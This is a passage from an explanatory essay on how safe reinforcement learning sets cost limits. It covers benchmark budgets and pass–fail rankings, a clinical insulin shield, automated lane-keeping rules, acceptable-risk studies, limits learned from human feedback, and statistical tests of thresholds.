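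A budget isn't always the only thing discouraging unsafe behaviour. In Armament Burden, an overloaded agent moves more slowly, which makes it harder to deliver weapons and earn reward, so it may stay under its carrying capacity even if it ignores the cost completely. In Collateral Damage, harming a neutral character doesn't slow the agent down, so preventing that harm depends more on the budget.

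These budgets help researchers compare methods but don't show how much harm is acceptable. The same is true of the separate limits that Li, Ruan and Geng chose and the ones that Spoor and colleagues recommend. In Collateral Damage, the budget is the amount of harm to bystanders that makes the game suitably difficult for today's agents. If future agents aim better, the benchmark's designers would have a good reason to lower the budget, even though harming a bystander would be no worse than before.

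### Zero tolerance

A limit of zero avoids the question of how many violations to accept. Most people would also choose it for serious injury. Ray and colleagues write that robots that work with people should never injure them while exploring. The tasks in HASARD would permit a limit of zero in principle, since the agent can always avoid cost.

A cost limit of zero is difficult to use because an agent can often meet it by doing nothing. On DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot has to reach goals among many hazards, seven of the eight constrained methods that Ji and colleagues tested had an average cost of zero. All seven would pass a zero-tolerance test, but they would be useless because none had a return above 0.09, compared with 42 for the unconstrained agent.

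On other tasks, a limit of zero is much easier to meet than it sounds. The humanoid trained with the PID version of the Lagrangian method was allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode, but it had a cost of 0.00 and a return of 6,621, the highest of any constrained humanoid. A cost of zero over a few test episodes doesn't prove that the robot never breaks its speed limit, but it suggests that there is no need to decide whether 25 unsafe steps are acceptable on this task.

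A designer could therefore look for a useful agent with almost no cost before settling on a looser limit. The Lagrangian method works badly at a limit of exactly zero, so a designer using it could train the agent at a small positive limit and then test whether its cost is zero.

### How pass–fail scoring changes the ranking

A benchmark with a limit also needs a rule for agents that narrowly exceed it. Ji and colleagues print results above their limit of 25 in grey and results within it in black, and mark the highest return within the limit in green as the best policy. The results for CarGoal1, in which a car must reach goals among hazards, show how much this rule can matter.

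| Training method | Return | Cost | Result at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.49 | 27.28 | fails |
| CPO | 26.23 | 40.71 | fails |
| PCPO | 20.64 | 35.41 | fails |
| RCPO | 18.49 | 21.45 | passes, ranked first |
| FOCOPS | 17.58 | 23.22 | passes |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.57 | 9.84 | passes |
| CUP | 6.38 | 15.67 | passes |
| PID Lagrangian | 1.00 | 61.71 | fails |

The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had more than four times the return of the one trained with CUP, but it ranks lower because it exceeded the safety limit by an average of 2.28 unsafe steps per episode. That is about one extra unsafe step in every 440, and with so few test episodes, the excess could easily be due to chance.

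The ranking looks even odder because a trivial change to a failing car would make it much better than the top-ranked one. Suppose the coin toss from the section on frontiers kept TRPO-Lagrangian's car parked in about one episode in twelve. Its average cost would fall to 25 and its return to about 25.2, well above the top-ranked car's 18.49.

Moving the limit slightly would also change the winner. Among the same cars, PPO-Lagrangian's would come first at a limit of 20, and TRPO-Lagrangian's at 30. This is only a rough guide, since the researchers trained all these cars to a limit of 25, and training to a different limit would produce different cars. Still, reporting only the winner at 25 omits that the order depends on a fairly arbitrary number.

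Researchers often accept costs slightly over the limit, but rarely specify how much excess they allow. FOCOPS had a cost of 152.36 against a limit of 151.99 on HalfCheetah, and 25.29 against 24.52 on Swimmer, about 3% over. Zhang and colleagues count both results as approximately meeting the limit, but criticise TRPO-Lagrangian for exceeding HalfCheetah's limit by nearly 9%. Most people would probably agree with both judgements. Under a strict rule, CPO would win on Swimmer because it was the only method within the limit, even though its return was 20.31 and FOCOPS's was 31.94.

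Averaging over tasks can hide much larger violations. Ji and colleagues write that all their safe methods kept the average cost within the limit on the running tasks. For TRPO-Lagrangian, this is true only of the average over all six robots, which was 24.4. The humanoid's cost was 59.85, more than twice the limit, while the Ant's was only 3.63.

Ray and colleagues measure the size of a violation as well as whether one occurred. They divide the amount by which an agent exceeds the limit by the amount by which an unconstrained agent exceeds it:

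violation = max(0, cost − d) / (unconstrained cost − d)

This makes it possible to average over tasks with very different costs, but it gives lower scores to violations on tasks where a reckless agent does very badly. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation is 2.28/33.91, or about 0.067, for the car on CarGoal1 and 34.85/934.76, or about 0.037, for the humanoid. The car's score is nearly twice the humanoid's, even though the car was 9% over the limit and the humanoid was 139% over.

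To compare versions of the same method, Ji and colleagues use another score, which divides average return by average cost after adjusting both for scale. PPO-Lagrangian would rank first on CarGoal1 by this score because its cost was so low. The score doesn't drop suddenly when cost passes 25, but it also ignores the limit. An agent can score well by reducing its cost far below the limit, and one that stands still and earns a tiny return at zero cost gets an infinite score.

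A table or graph that shows both return and cost avoids most of these problems, because readers can apply their own limit and judge whether a small miss matters. A strict pass–fail rule is a poor way to decide which training method is best, but it still makes sense when someone has to approve or reject a particular machine, because a rule with an unstated tolerance is easy to bend.

### What a benchmark limit can tell a designer

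None of these ways of choosing a positive limit depends on how much harm an unsafe step does. A critic could reasonably object that the resulting scores measure training methods and have no bearing on whether an agent is safe enough to use.

The way Ray and colleagues count cost supports this objection. In the button tasks, a step costs 1 if the robot is in a hazardous zone, touches a moving obstacle or presses the wrong button. It still costs 1 if several of these happen at once, and the same limit covers them all. A robot could reach the limit of 25 by driving over painted circles or by running into things. Anyone who chose the limit based on injuries or damage would have given these events different costs or separate limits.

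Benchmark designers accept much of this. Ray and colleagues say practical problems in robotics inspired their tasks, but the tasks don't simulate those problems exactly. Ji and colleagues warn that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over to complex applications where safety is critical, and they suggest testing the trained policies on physical robots. Tomilin and colleagues say they don't intend HASARD to reproduce the full complexity of the real world, and offer it as a foundation for methods that others can develop further.

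The best defence of these limits is that a benchmark tests whether a method can keep an agent within whatever limit a designer chooses, so the number itself doesn't have to be meaningful. Similarly, someone can test a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight without knowing what its owner will cook. Ray and colleagues leave the limit to the designer, which fits this view because it separates enforcing a limit from choosing its value.

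This defence is partly right, but a method that works at a limit of 25 may fail at the limit a designer needs. Spoor and colleagues found that the best method usually changed between the two limits they tried on each task. Zhang and colleagues used three limits, which is more informative than using one, but even the strictest allowed a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost.

Limits on serious harm would usually be much lower than 25 unsafe steps per episode, and enforcing them is a different kind of problem. Ray and colleagues trained their small robots and cars on batches of 30 episodes. At 25 unsafe steps per episode, each batch contains about 750, which is plenty for estimating the average and learning what causes them.

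If the limit were instead one unsafe step in 1,000 episodes, even an agent that exactly met it would have no unsafe steps in most batches, so the Lagrangian method would keep lowering its penalty. When an unsafe step did occur, the average for that batch would be at least 1/30, about 33 times the limit, and the penalty would rise. The penalty would therefore rise and fall mostly by chance. Testing with a limit of 25 can't reveal this weakness, because unsafe steps are so common at that limit.

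Benchmark results are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If a method can't keep a simulated car near the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, even with hundreds of such steps to learn from in every batch, a designer has little reason to trust it where violations are rare and damaging. A method that succeeds still has to be tested at the limit the real machine needs. Benchmark builders could add tasks with rare violations and limits well below one per episode, although scoring methods on them would take far more test episodes.

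## Deriving a limit from harm, accepted risk and human judgement

In diabetes care, some limits exist before anyone trains an agent. Doctors classify blood glucose below 70 mg/dL as hypoglycaemia and below 54 as severe hypoglycaemia, which can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. Glucose above 180 is too high, but it usually takes longer to cause damage. Anyone building an agent that recommends insulin can start from these numbers, which reflect harm, unlike the benchmarks' limit of 25. They still have to choose a margin, because an agent that waits until glucose falls to 54 will respond too late.

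### Two margins for blood glucose

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) chose such margins for simulated patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes. Every five minutes, their agents can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, or both. The researchers used eight training methods, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and trained each agent on a single patient. They then tested the agents on nine other patients over a simulated week.

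Agents trained with seven of the eight methods kept their training patient's glucose between 70 and 180 for 83% to 89% of the time, but kept new patients in that range for 74% to 78% of the time. With the eighth method, PCPO, the figure was below 40% for both the training patient and the new ones. The agents had learned how one body responds to insulin, so meeting a cost limit on that body was a poor predictor of their safety on others.

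To protect the new patients, Kwon and colleagues added a shield with two lower thresholds.

| Shield threshold | Clinical limit | Margin | What the shield does | What the margin has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg/dL, current reading | 54 | 6 | calls for 15 g of carbohydrate and blocks insulin | further fall before the carbohydrate works, and sensor error |
| 80 mg/dL, lowest predicted value | 70 | 10 | penalises the action that leads to it | errors in the prediction |

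The rescue threshold of 60 mg/dL doesn't depend on any prediction, so it still works if the predictor fails. Kwon and colleagues don't explain why a margin of 6 mg/dL above 54 is enough. If glucose falls by 1 mg/dL per minute, it takes six minutes to drop from 60 to 54, slightly longer than the five minutes between decisions. At 2 mg/dL per minute, a patient can go from 61, which doesn't trigger the rescue, to 51 at the next reading. The simulated sensor can also drift by up to 10%. When it reads 10% high, a displayed 60 is really 54.5, which leaves a margin of about 0.5 mg/dL before the patient eats anything.

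The threshold of 80 has a more explicit justification. A network predicts how glucose will change after each candidate action. If it never overestimates glucose by more than 10, a predicted minimum of 80 means a true minimum of at least 70. Kwon and colleagues prove a version of this with probabilities. Suppose the network's overestimates stay within ε throughout the forecast with probability at least 1 − α. Any action the shield permits then keeps glucose at or above the clinical limit with at least that probability, as long as

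shield threshold = clinical limit + ε

Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 because it is about twice the network's root-mean-square error of 4.42. That error is an average over the whole forecast, but the theorem uses the largest overestimate at any point in it. They don't report how often the largest overestimate exceeds 10, so α is unknown.

The predictor is also much less accurate on unfamiliar patients. In an appendix, its mean absolute error ranges from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. Root-mean-square error is never smaller than mean absolute error, so a margin of twice the root-mean-square error would be at least 60 for those children, and the threshold would be at least 130. That is in the middle of the target range, so the shield would flag many harmless actions. A margin of 10 is too small for these children and a margin of 60 is too large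 to be usable, so choosing a sensible threshold for them requires a better predictor.

The protection is also limited because the shield makes a flagged action less likely but doesn't rule it out. With the mildest of the three penalties the researchers tried, a flagged action that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time over a single safe alternative still has a 6% chance of being chosen. The shield also pauses its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. The simulator itself refuses insulin below 70, but the agent otherwise has no forecasts to protect it when hypoglycaemia is closest.

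Despite these weaknesses, the shield helped. These are its results for new patients with type 1 diabetes, alongside those of a simpler shield that follows fixed rules and makes no predictions.

| Agent and shield | Time in range | Hypoglycaemic events | Hyperglycaemic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
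| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, predictive shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The gains were largest for patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. The predictive shield raised their time in range by about 14 percentage points, to 93% with PPO-Lagrangian and 95% with CPO. The gains were mostly smaller for type 2 patients without a pump, and their glucose varied more than before with three of the eight methods.

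The fixed rules prevented the most lows and caused the most highs. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to reacting to the current reading instead of predicting the next ones. They may be right, but the fixed rules also start a rescue at 70 instead of 60, and block insulin below 100 if glucose is falling. Without a test of the fixed rules at 60, nobody can separate the effects of prediction and the thresholds. The table also shows why a harm-based threshold must account for more than one kind of harm, since a designer who counted only hypoglycaemia would choose the fixed rules for both agents.

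### A cost limit with a clinical meaning

The clinical limits determine what counts as unsafe in this simulator, but they don't determine the cost limit. Kwon and colleagues trained every agent with a limit of 100 per simulated day and give no clinical reason for it. For a steady glucose level G between 54 and 70, their formula gives a cost per step of

0.35 × 3 × (70 − G) / 20

Staying at 64 mg/dL would add 0.315 per step, or about 91 over the day's 288 steps. If the limit applies to the plain sum, an agent could keep a patient hypoglycaemic all day without exceeding it.

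Medicine offers a better starting point. The 2019 international consensus on time in range, which Kwon and colleagues cite for their target of 70 to 180, recommends that most adults with diabetes spend less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54. In a day of 288 steps, that means at most 11 below 70 and at most 2 below 54. A designer could count each kind of step separately and use these numbers as daily cost limits. Doctors could then dispute them without knowing reinforcement learning. The limits apply to an average, so the designer would also have to check individual patients.

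### A driving rule based on what braking can prevent

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, derives a limit from physics. These systems steer and brake a car within its lane, and an amended version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023 allows them at up to 130 km/h. When a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

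v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v turns this into a gap of v²/12 + 0.35v. The first part is the stopping distance at 6 m/s², the braking rate used in the earlier shield example, and the second is the distance covered during a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the system has to cope with any gap above about 40 m, made up of 33 m for braking and 7 m for the delay. At 10 m/s the figure is about 12 m.

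The regulation also requires the gap to be measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. Without these details, two testers could watch the same manoeuvre and disagree about whether the car had enough warning.

Unlike a limit on average cost, this acceptance criterion applies to each collision separately. A car that hits a vehicle cutting in 50 m ahead at a closing speed of 20 m/s fails, however good the rest of its record. But the criterion doesn't limit how often a car may have collisions that the rule classes as unavoidable. A car that habitually speeds past slow queues will meet more sudden cut-ins than one that slows down, so somebody still has to decide how much risk of unavoidable collisions to accept.

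### How much risk people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk is acceptable from the risks society already tolerated. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated benefits of activities such as driving and flying. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. He also found that accepted risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. He proposed the risk of death from disease, roughly one death per million hours, as a yardstick.

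This approach is appealing because it relies on what people do when the stakes are real. The main objection is that putting up with a risk isn't the same as accepting it. A worker may not know how dangerous a machine is, or may have no other job to go to. A limit based on existing risks would then allow risks that result from past neglect.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how risky each could acceptably be. The participants considered most of the existing risks too high, which conflicts with Starr's assumption that existing risks are roughly acceptable. They accepted higher risks from activities they thought more beneficial, although their judgements of existing risk had little relation to benefit.

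However, survey respondents can demand that a robot be ten times safer without having to accept slower deliveries, and a differently worded question may produce a different number. The respondents may also not be the people at risk, and 76 members of one organisation are a narrow sample on which to base anyone else's limit.

For situations that its formulas don't cover, Regulation 157 uses a third standard, which requires the system to reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver would. The regulation's guidance includes a model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger of a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, this driver needs a gap of about 55 m when the cut-in becomes noticeable to avoid a collision.

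A comparison like this is easy to explain and engineers can test it. Its main fault is that it allows a machine to fail wherever a human would, even if the machine could do better. A system that reacted in 0.35 seconds and braked equally hard would need only about 39 m. If the gap were 45 m, the system could prevent a collision that would be acceptable under the human standard. A machine can also match people on average while making mistakes that a careful person wouldn't make, and a software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day.

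The human standard therefore works better as a minimum than as a target. The cut-in formula provides a stricter test when engineers know what the machine can do. People's judgements are most useful for deciding how much of the remaining risk is worth the benefit, which neither standard determines.

### From a rate per hour to a limit per episode

Suppose a warehouse decides to tolerate one injury per 10,000 hours of robot operation. (This number and the ones that follow are invented.) If injuries happen at a constant rate r, the probability of at least one in an episode of length T is

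p = 1 − e^(−rT), which is close to rT when rT is small

An episode of 1,000 steps, each lasting a twentieth of a second, takes 50 seconds. The tolerated probability of an injury in one episode is then about 1.4 in a million, or one in 720,000.

A cost limit usually counts unsafe steps, most of which don't injure anyone. To convert the tolerated rate into a cost limit, the designer also needs q, the chance that an unsafe step causes an injury:

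d = rT / q

| Chance that an unsafe step causes an injury | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10 million | 14 |
| 1 in 18 million | 25 |

The benchmarks' limit of 25 would therefore suit this warehouse only if one in 18 million unsafe steps led to an injury. If one in 100,000 did, a robot that used its full allowance would injure someone about once every 56 hours.

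The conversion's accuracy depends on q, which is hard to measure and can change as the agent learns. Two robots may spend the same number of steps too close to people, but the faster one will hurt them more. Unsafe steps also come in runs. If a robot stays near a worker for 20 steps, the danger may depend mostly on the first, in which case it would be better to count approaches and estimate the chance of injury per approach. An engineer could reduce both problems by defining the cost more narrowly, for example as contact above a certain force, so that q is closer to 1. The cost limit would then be tiny, but it would depend on fewer guesses.

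Under an hourly limit, a robot that takes twice as long to do the same work is allowed twice as many injuries, so a limit per delivery may be fairer. A rate that sounds low for one robot may also add up to many injuries across a fleet. If 500 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, one injury per 10,000 hours comes to 200 injuries a year. If the tolerance covers several hazards, such as collisions, dropped loads and fires, it has to be divided among them.

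### Inferring a limit from demonstrations

People can often behave safely without being able to state a numerical limit. A program can try to infer the limit from their behaviour, which is Starr's approach applied to individuals.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the reward is known and that an expert maximises it within an unknown limit on average cost. The method starts with a guess at the cost function and trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the limit. If that policy behaves differently from the expert, the method raises the cost of what the policy did, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. It then trains a new policy and repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the expert.

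Demonstrations can't reveal the cost function and the limit separately. Suppose an expert steers the marked-zone robot and spends 25 steps per episode in the zones. The program could infer a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 25, or a cost of 2 and a limit of 50, or a cost of 0.04 and a limit of 1. For any positive k,

E[kc₁ + kc₂ + … + kc_T] ≤ kd

holds for exactly the same policies as the original limit. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because every policy that fits one version fits all of them. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the limit, which they write as β, before training, and learn only the cost function.

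Gaurav and colleagues tried β values of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on two small grid worlds. With a higher β, the learned cost function marked more squares as costly and matched the true one less closely, though they show this only as maps, without giving the size of the error. They explain that a higher limit allows the agent to visit more of the costly squares. The choice of β would make no difference if the program could learn costs of any size.

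Their network can only output costs between 0 and 1, so the usual rescaling doesn't work. Ignoring discounting, one visit to a square with a cost of 1 breaks a limit of 0.99, but breaking a limit of 5.99 takes six visits. To rule out a short cut through two forbidden squares under the higher limit, the program must also assign costs to other squares along the route, even if they are harmless. β is therefore a setting of the learning method, and 5.99 doesn't mean that the expert tolerated six times as much harm as 0.99.

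A worse ambiguity appears in the proof that the ideal version of the method recovers the expert's behaviour. The proof uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert exactly meets the limit. Any policy that earned more than the expert would break this limit, so the expert's policy is the best one allowed. This cost function explains the demonstrations perfectly but contains no information about danger. If the expert was slow because they were tired, the program could learn that going faster is unsafe.

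Gaurav and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of real traffic on German motorways. The learned constraint kept cars 60 to 80 m apart at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m apart at 40 m/s, measured between the centres of the vehicles. The true constraint is unknown, so these distances can't be checked directly, but they can be compared with the stopping distances when braking at 6 m/s², which are 33 m and 133 m. The learned gap leaves plenty of room to stop for a stationary obstacle at the lower speed, but almost no margin at the higher one. The constraint may describe fairly well how people drive, but it doesn't show that driving this way is safe enough.

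### Learning from comparisons

Asking people to judge behaviour avoids the need for expert demonstrations and is more like the survey by Fischhoff and colleagues. Li and colleagues, whose test of a single limit on six robot tasks was described earlier, ask a person which episode in each pair is safer and whether each one is safe or unsafe. They set the limit to 0 and use the answers to train a cost function that should give safe episodes a cost at or below 0 and unsafe ones a cost above 0.

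The standard model for such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 as

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are the learned total costs. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so comparisons alone can't locate the limit. The safe and unsafe labels can, because they show which side of 0 each episode belongs on.

Even perfect answers don't determine the average cost, though, and the limit applies to that average. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 10, 10, 10 and 90, and the true limit is 25. The average is 30, so the policy is over the limit. A program could learn costs of −1, −1, −1 and 1, which rank the episodes correctly and put each one on the right side of a limit of 0. Their average is −0.5, so the policy passes.

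Li and colleagues argue that this happens often, because true costs have a long tail of very bad episodes whose costs the standard model underestimates. They add a dead zone, a gap of size δ above the limit, so that training pushes the cost of unsafe episodes above δ instead of just above 0. If the bad episode in the example ended up at 4, the average would be 0.25 and the policy would correctly fail.

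| Task | True limit | Cost with the standard model | Cost with the dead zone | Cost when training on the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The dead zone brought the true cost within the limit on all three tasks. The return stayed close to that of the agent with the true cost on Goal and Button, but was about a third lower on Push.

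The researchers' main evidence for setting the size of the dead zone at δ = 1 is that this value made the learned costs closest to the true ones. A designer who needed this method wouldn't have the true costs for comparison. During training, the program adjusts δ using only people's labels, until the share of episodes it predicts to be unsafe matches the share that people call unsafe. But that share doesn't depend on how costly each unsafe episode is, so it would be the same if the bad episode had cost 900 instead of 90.

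Li and colleagues also assume that people never make mistakes or contradict each other. Some disagreement would be informative, because perfectly consistent answers show only the order of the episodes. In the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of answers favour the safer episode when the costs differ by 1, and 95% do when they differ by 3, so the size of the difference can be estimated from the amount of disagreement.

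### Learning from pass–fail labels alone

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, ask for even less. Their program receives only one label for each run, safe or unsafe, and knows neither the costs nor the budget nor how many separate limits there are. The obvious approach is to learn a cost for each step and a budget b, and to estimate the probability that a run is safe as

1 / (1 + e^(total cost − b))

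Low and Kumar point out that adding the same constant to the total cost and the budget leaves this probability unchanged. For the marked-zone robot, a run with a cost of 30 against a budget of 25 gets the same label as one with a cost of 130 against a budget of 125. The program could produce the second version by adding 0.1 to the cost of each of 1,000 steps, including those when the robot did nothing dangerous. The learned budget would then be 125, which has no meaning outside that program.

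TraCeS estimates the probability that the run so far is safe, rather than learning a budget. It gives each step a credit equal to the factor by which the step changes that probability. If the estimate is 0.9 before a step and 0.6 after it, the step's credit is 0.67. A harmless step has a credit of 1, even in a run that is already unsafe. Multiplying all the credits gives the probability that the whole run is safe.

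The designer now chooses the share of runs that should be safe, which Low and Kumar set to 0.9. They warn that requiring every run to be safe would make the policy very conservative. A required share is easier to discuss than a budget in unknown units, but like any chance constraint, it doesn't limit how bad the unsafe runs are.

The 0.9 also changes its meaning during training. To use standard methods, Low and Kumar replace the product of the credits with a discounted sum of their logarithms, and require

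E[log(credit₀) + γ log(credit₁) + γ² log(credit₂) + …] ≥ log 0.9

Without discounting, this is stricter than the original requirement. If 99 of 100 runs are certainly safe and the program assigns the last one a 0.00001 chance of being safe, the average logarithm is about −0.115. That is below log 0.9 (about −0.105), so the policy fails even though 99% of its runs are safe.

Discounting can make the requirement far too lenient. Suppose every run goes wrong at step 500, where its estimated chance of being safe falls from 1 to 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the discounted logarithm is only about −0.03, and the policy passes although nearly all its runs are unsafe. Low and Kumar justify the logarithms with an inequality that guarantees the original requirement, but the guarantee fails once they add the discount. Anyone using the method should therefore count the safe runs directly.

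Low and Kumar report results close to those of PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs and budget, but their labels came from a script that applied the true limit without error. Human labellers would tire, disagree about borderline runs and perhaps become more lenient after seeing many bad ones, and all of this would affect the learned limit.

A designer can make learned costs easier to compare with harm by fixing two points on the cost scale. Setting the cost of a parked robot to 0 prevents the program from adding a constant to every step, and setting the cost of one well-understood event, such as a contact at a measured force, to 1 prevents it from multiplying every cost by an arbitrary factor. If the limit inferred from people's labels is then 0.5 contacts per episode, the warehouse can compare it with the injury rate it has agreed to tolerate. With 50-second episodes, that limit allows 36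 contacts an hour. If the warehouse tolerates one injury per 10,000 hours, no more than one in 360,000 contacts can hurt anyone.

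## Calibrating and testing a threshold with data

Suppose the marked-zone robot has an average cost of 23 over ten test episodes, against a limit of 25, and its cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 20. The average is below the limit, but ten other episodes could easily have averaged 30. A better test compares the limit with a one-sided 95% upper bound, a figure that lies above the true average in about 95% of tests:

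upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of episodes, and t is 1.83 for ten episodes and about 1.65 for tests with many episodes. The robot's upper bound is 34.6, so the data don't support a pass. With the same average and standard deviation, it would take about 270 episodes to lower the bound to 25.

Even with 270 episodes, a robot whose true average is 23 will fail about half the time because its measured average will be higher than 23. Raising its chance of passing to 90% takes about 860 episodes.

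### What the test assumes

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, resemble those the robot will meet in use, and were not used to choose the policy. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) meets the last condition by fixing the policy first and then drawing test episodes independently of training and model selection.

The formula also works badly if a few episodes are extremely costly. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000, those episodes alone add 10 to the average, but a test of ten episodes has a 90% chance of including none of them. Some bounds, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, assume only that costs stay within a known range. If that range is 0 to 1,000, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 6,500 episodes to support a pass for this robot. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applied this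 kind of bound to policies for fifteen simulated tasks. The average cost was within budget on twelve tasks, but the bound confirmed this in every training run for only ten of them.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

so 300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for a simulated robot with a speed limit, and finds that about 45 clean episodes are enough to support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The number rises quickly when failures occur. With one failure, supporting a rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 473 runs.

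A good agent can fail this test too. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate has to be about 1 in 2,850. At the warehouse's tolerance of one injury per 720,000 episodes, the test would take over two million episodes without an injury, or about 30,000 hours of operation. That is impractical before the first robot starts work, so designers count near misses or contacts and estimate how often those lead to injury.

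*CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by continuing a test only while a pass still looks possible. This can make the test too lenient. Suppose a tester passes an agent that completes 300 runs without a failure. If there is exactly one failure, the tester extends the test to 473 runs and passes the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.5% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The tester can avoid this by dividing the 5% between the two checks beforehand.

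### Training to a stricter limit than the one tested

Agents trained with the Lagrangian method tend to use up their whole allowance, so a robot trained to a limit of 25 may have a true average of almost exactly 25. It would then pass the upper-bound test only about 5% of the time, however many episodes the tester ran. Training to a lower limit makes the test much easier to pass. These figures assume the standard deviation stays at 20.

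| True average cost | Episodes for a 90% chance of passing at 25 |
|---|---|
| 23 | about 860 |
| 20 | about 140 |
| 15 | about 36 |

A stricter training limit shortens the test but lowers the agent's return by an amount that depends on the task. In Spoor and colleagues' results, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 removed most of the return on Goal and almost none on Circle. In a fast simulator, it may make more sense to train to a limit of 23 and run 860 test episodes. On a physical robot, where every episode takes staff time, a stricter training limit is often the better choice.

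Adjusting the limit works only if the agent responds to it. Haroon and Fleming tested CDT, a method that learns from recorded episodes and takes a cost target as an input. On eight navigation tasks, its average cost exceeded the budget of 25 at every target they tried, down to a fifth of the budget, so lowering the target further would not have helped.

### Choosing when to intervene

The designer of a shield or recovery policy must set its threshold before the final test, and can choose it using runs whose outcomes are known. *SEVI* does this for three robot tasks: pulling the middle block from a stack of three, placing a square nut on a peg, and inserting a USB connector with a physical arm. Its recovery policy takes over when either predicted risk or uncertainty is too high.

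For each task, the researchers set aside 50 successful runs and 50 failures. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions, ruling out pairs that accepted or rejected nearly everything. They then kept the thresholds fixed while the robot learned.

| Task | Risk threshold | Uncertainty threshold | Change in success after moving both by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
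| Block stack | 0.44 | 0.56 | less than 8% |
| Nut and peg | 0.61 | 0.64 | less than 9% |
| USB connector | 0.65 | 0.45 | less than 5% |

Adding the uncertainty threshold to the risk threshold reduced the arm's average number of unsafe events in three hours of training on the USB task from 32 to 15. It also raised the final success rate from 66% to 83%.

The sensitivity test gives limited reassurance because it measures only success. The thresholds are meant to prevent unsafe events, and *SEVI* doesn't report how often those occurred at different thresholds. A looser threshold could leave success almost unchanged while doubling the number of times the arm pressed too hard. Fifty failures are also too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If a threshold catches 41 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%.

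The phrase "best separates" also leaves out how bad each kind of error is. Lowering a risk threshold catches more dangerous actions but blocks more harmless ones. The right balance depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm, and on how common hazards are.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this trade-off in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze containing a block, and a filter brakes the ball if a network's danger score for the next action is too high. The researchers count an action as a hazard if the action or the braking after it makes the ball touch the block or a wall. In the recorded data, 16.8% of actions are hazards.

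The first two columns below come from their best filter. The other columns give the total harm per 1,000 actions if each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed hazard counts as 1, 10 or 100.

| Hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Harm if a miss counts as 1 | Harm if a miss counts as 10 | Harm if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 233 | 236 | **267** |
| 1% | 20.5% | 172 | 187 | 339 |
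| 2% | 16.1% | 137 | **168** | 470 |
| 5% | 11.4% | 103 | 179 | 935 |
| 20% | 4.4% | **70** | 373 | 3,397 |

The best threshold blocks more than a quarter of safe actions if the designer considers a collision 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and lets a fifth of hazards through if the designer considers them equally bad. If only 1% of actions were hazards, however, the best threshold at the 100-to-1 ratio would miss 5% of them, because there would be many more safe actions to interrupt.

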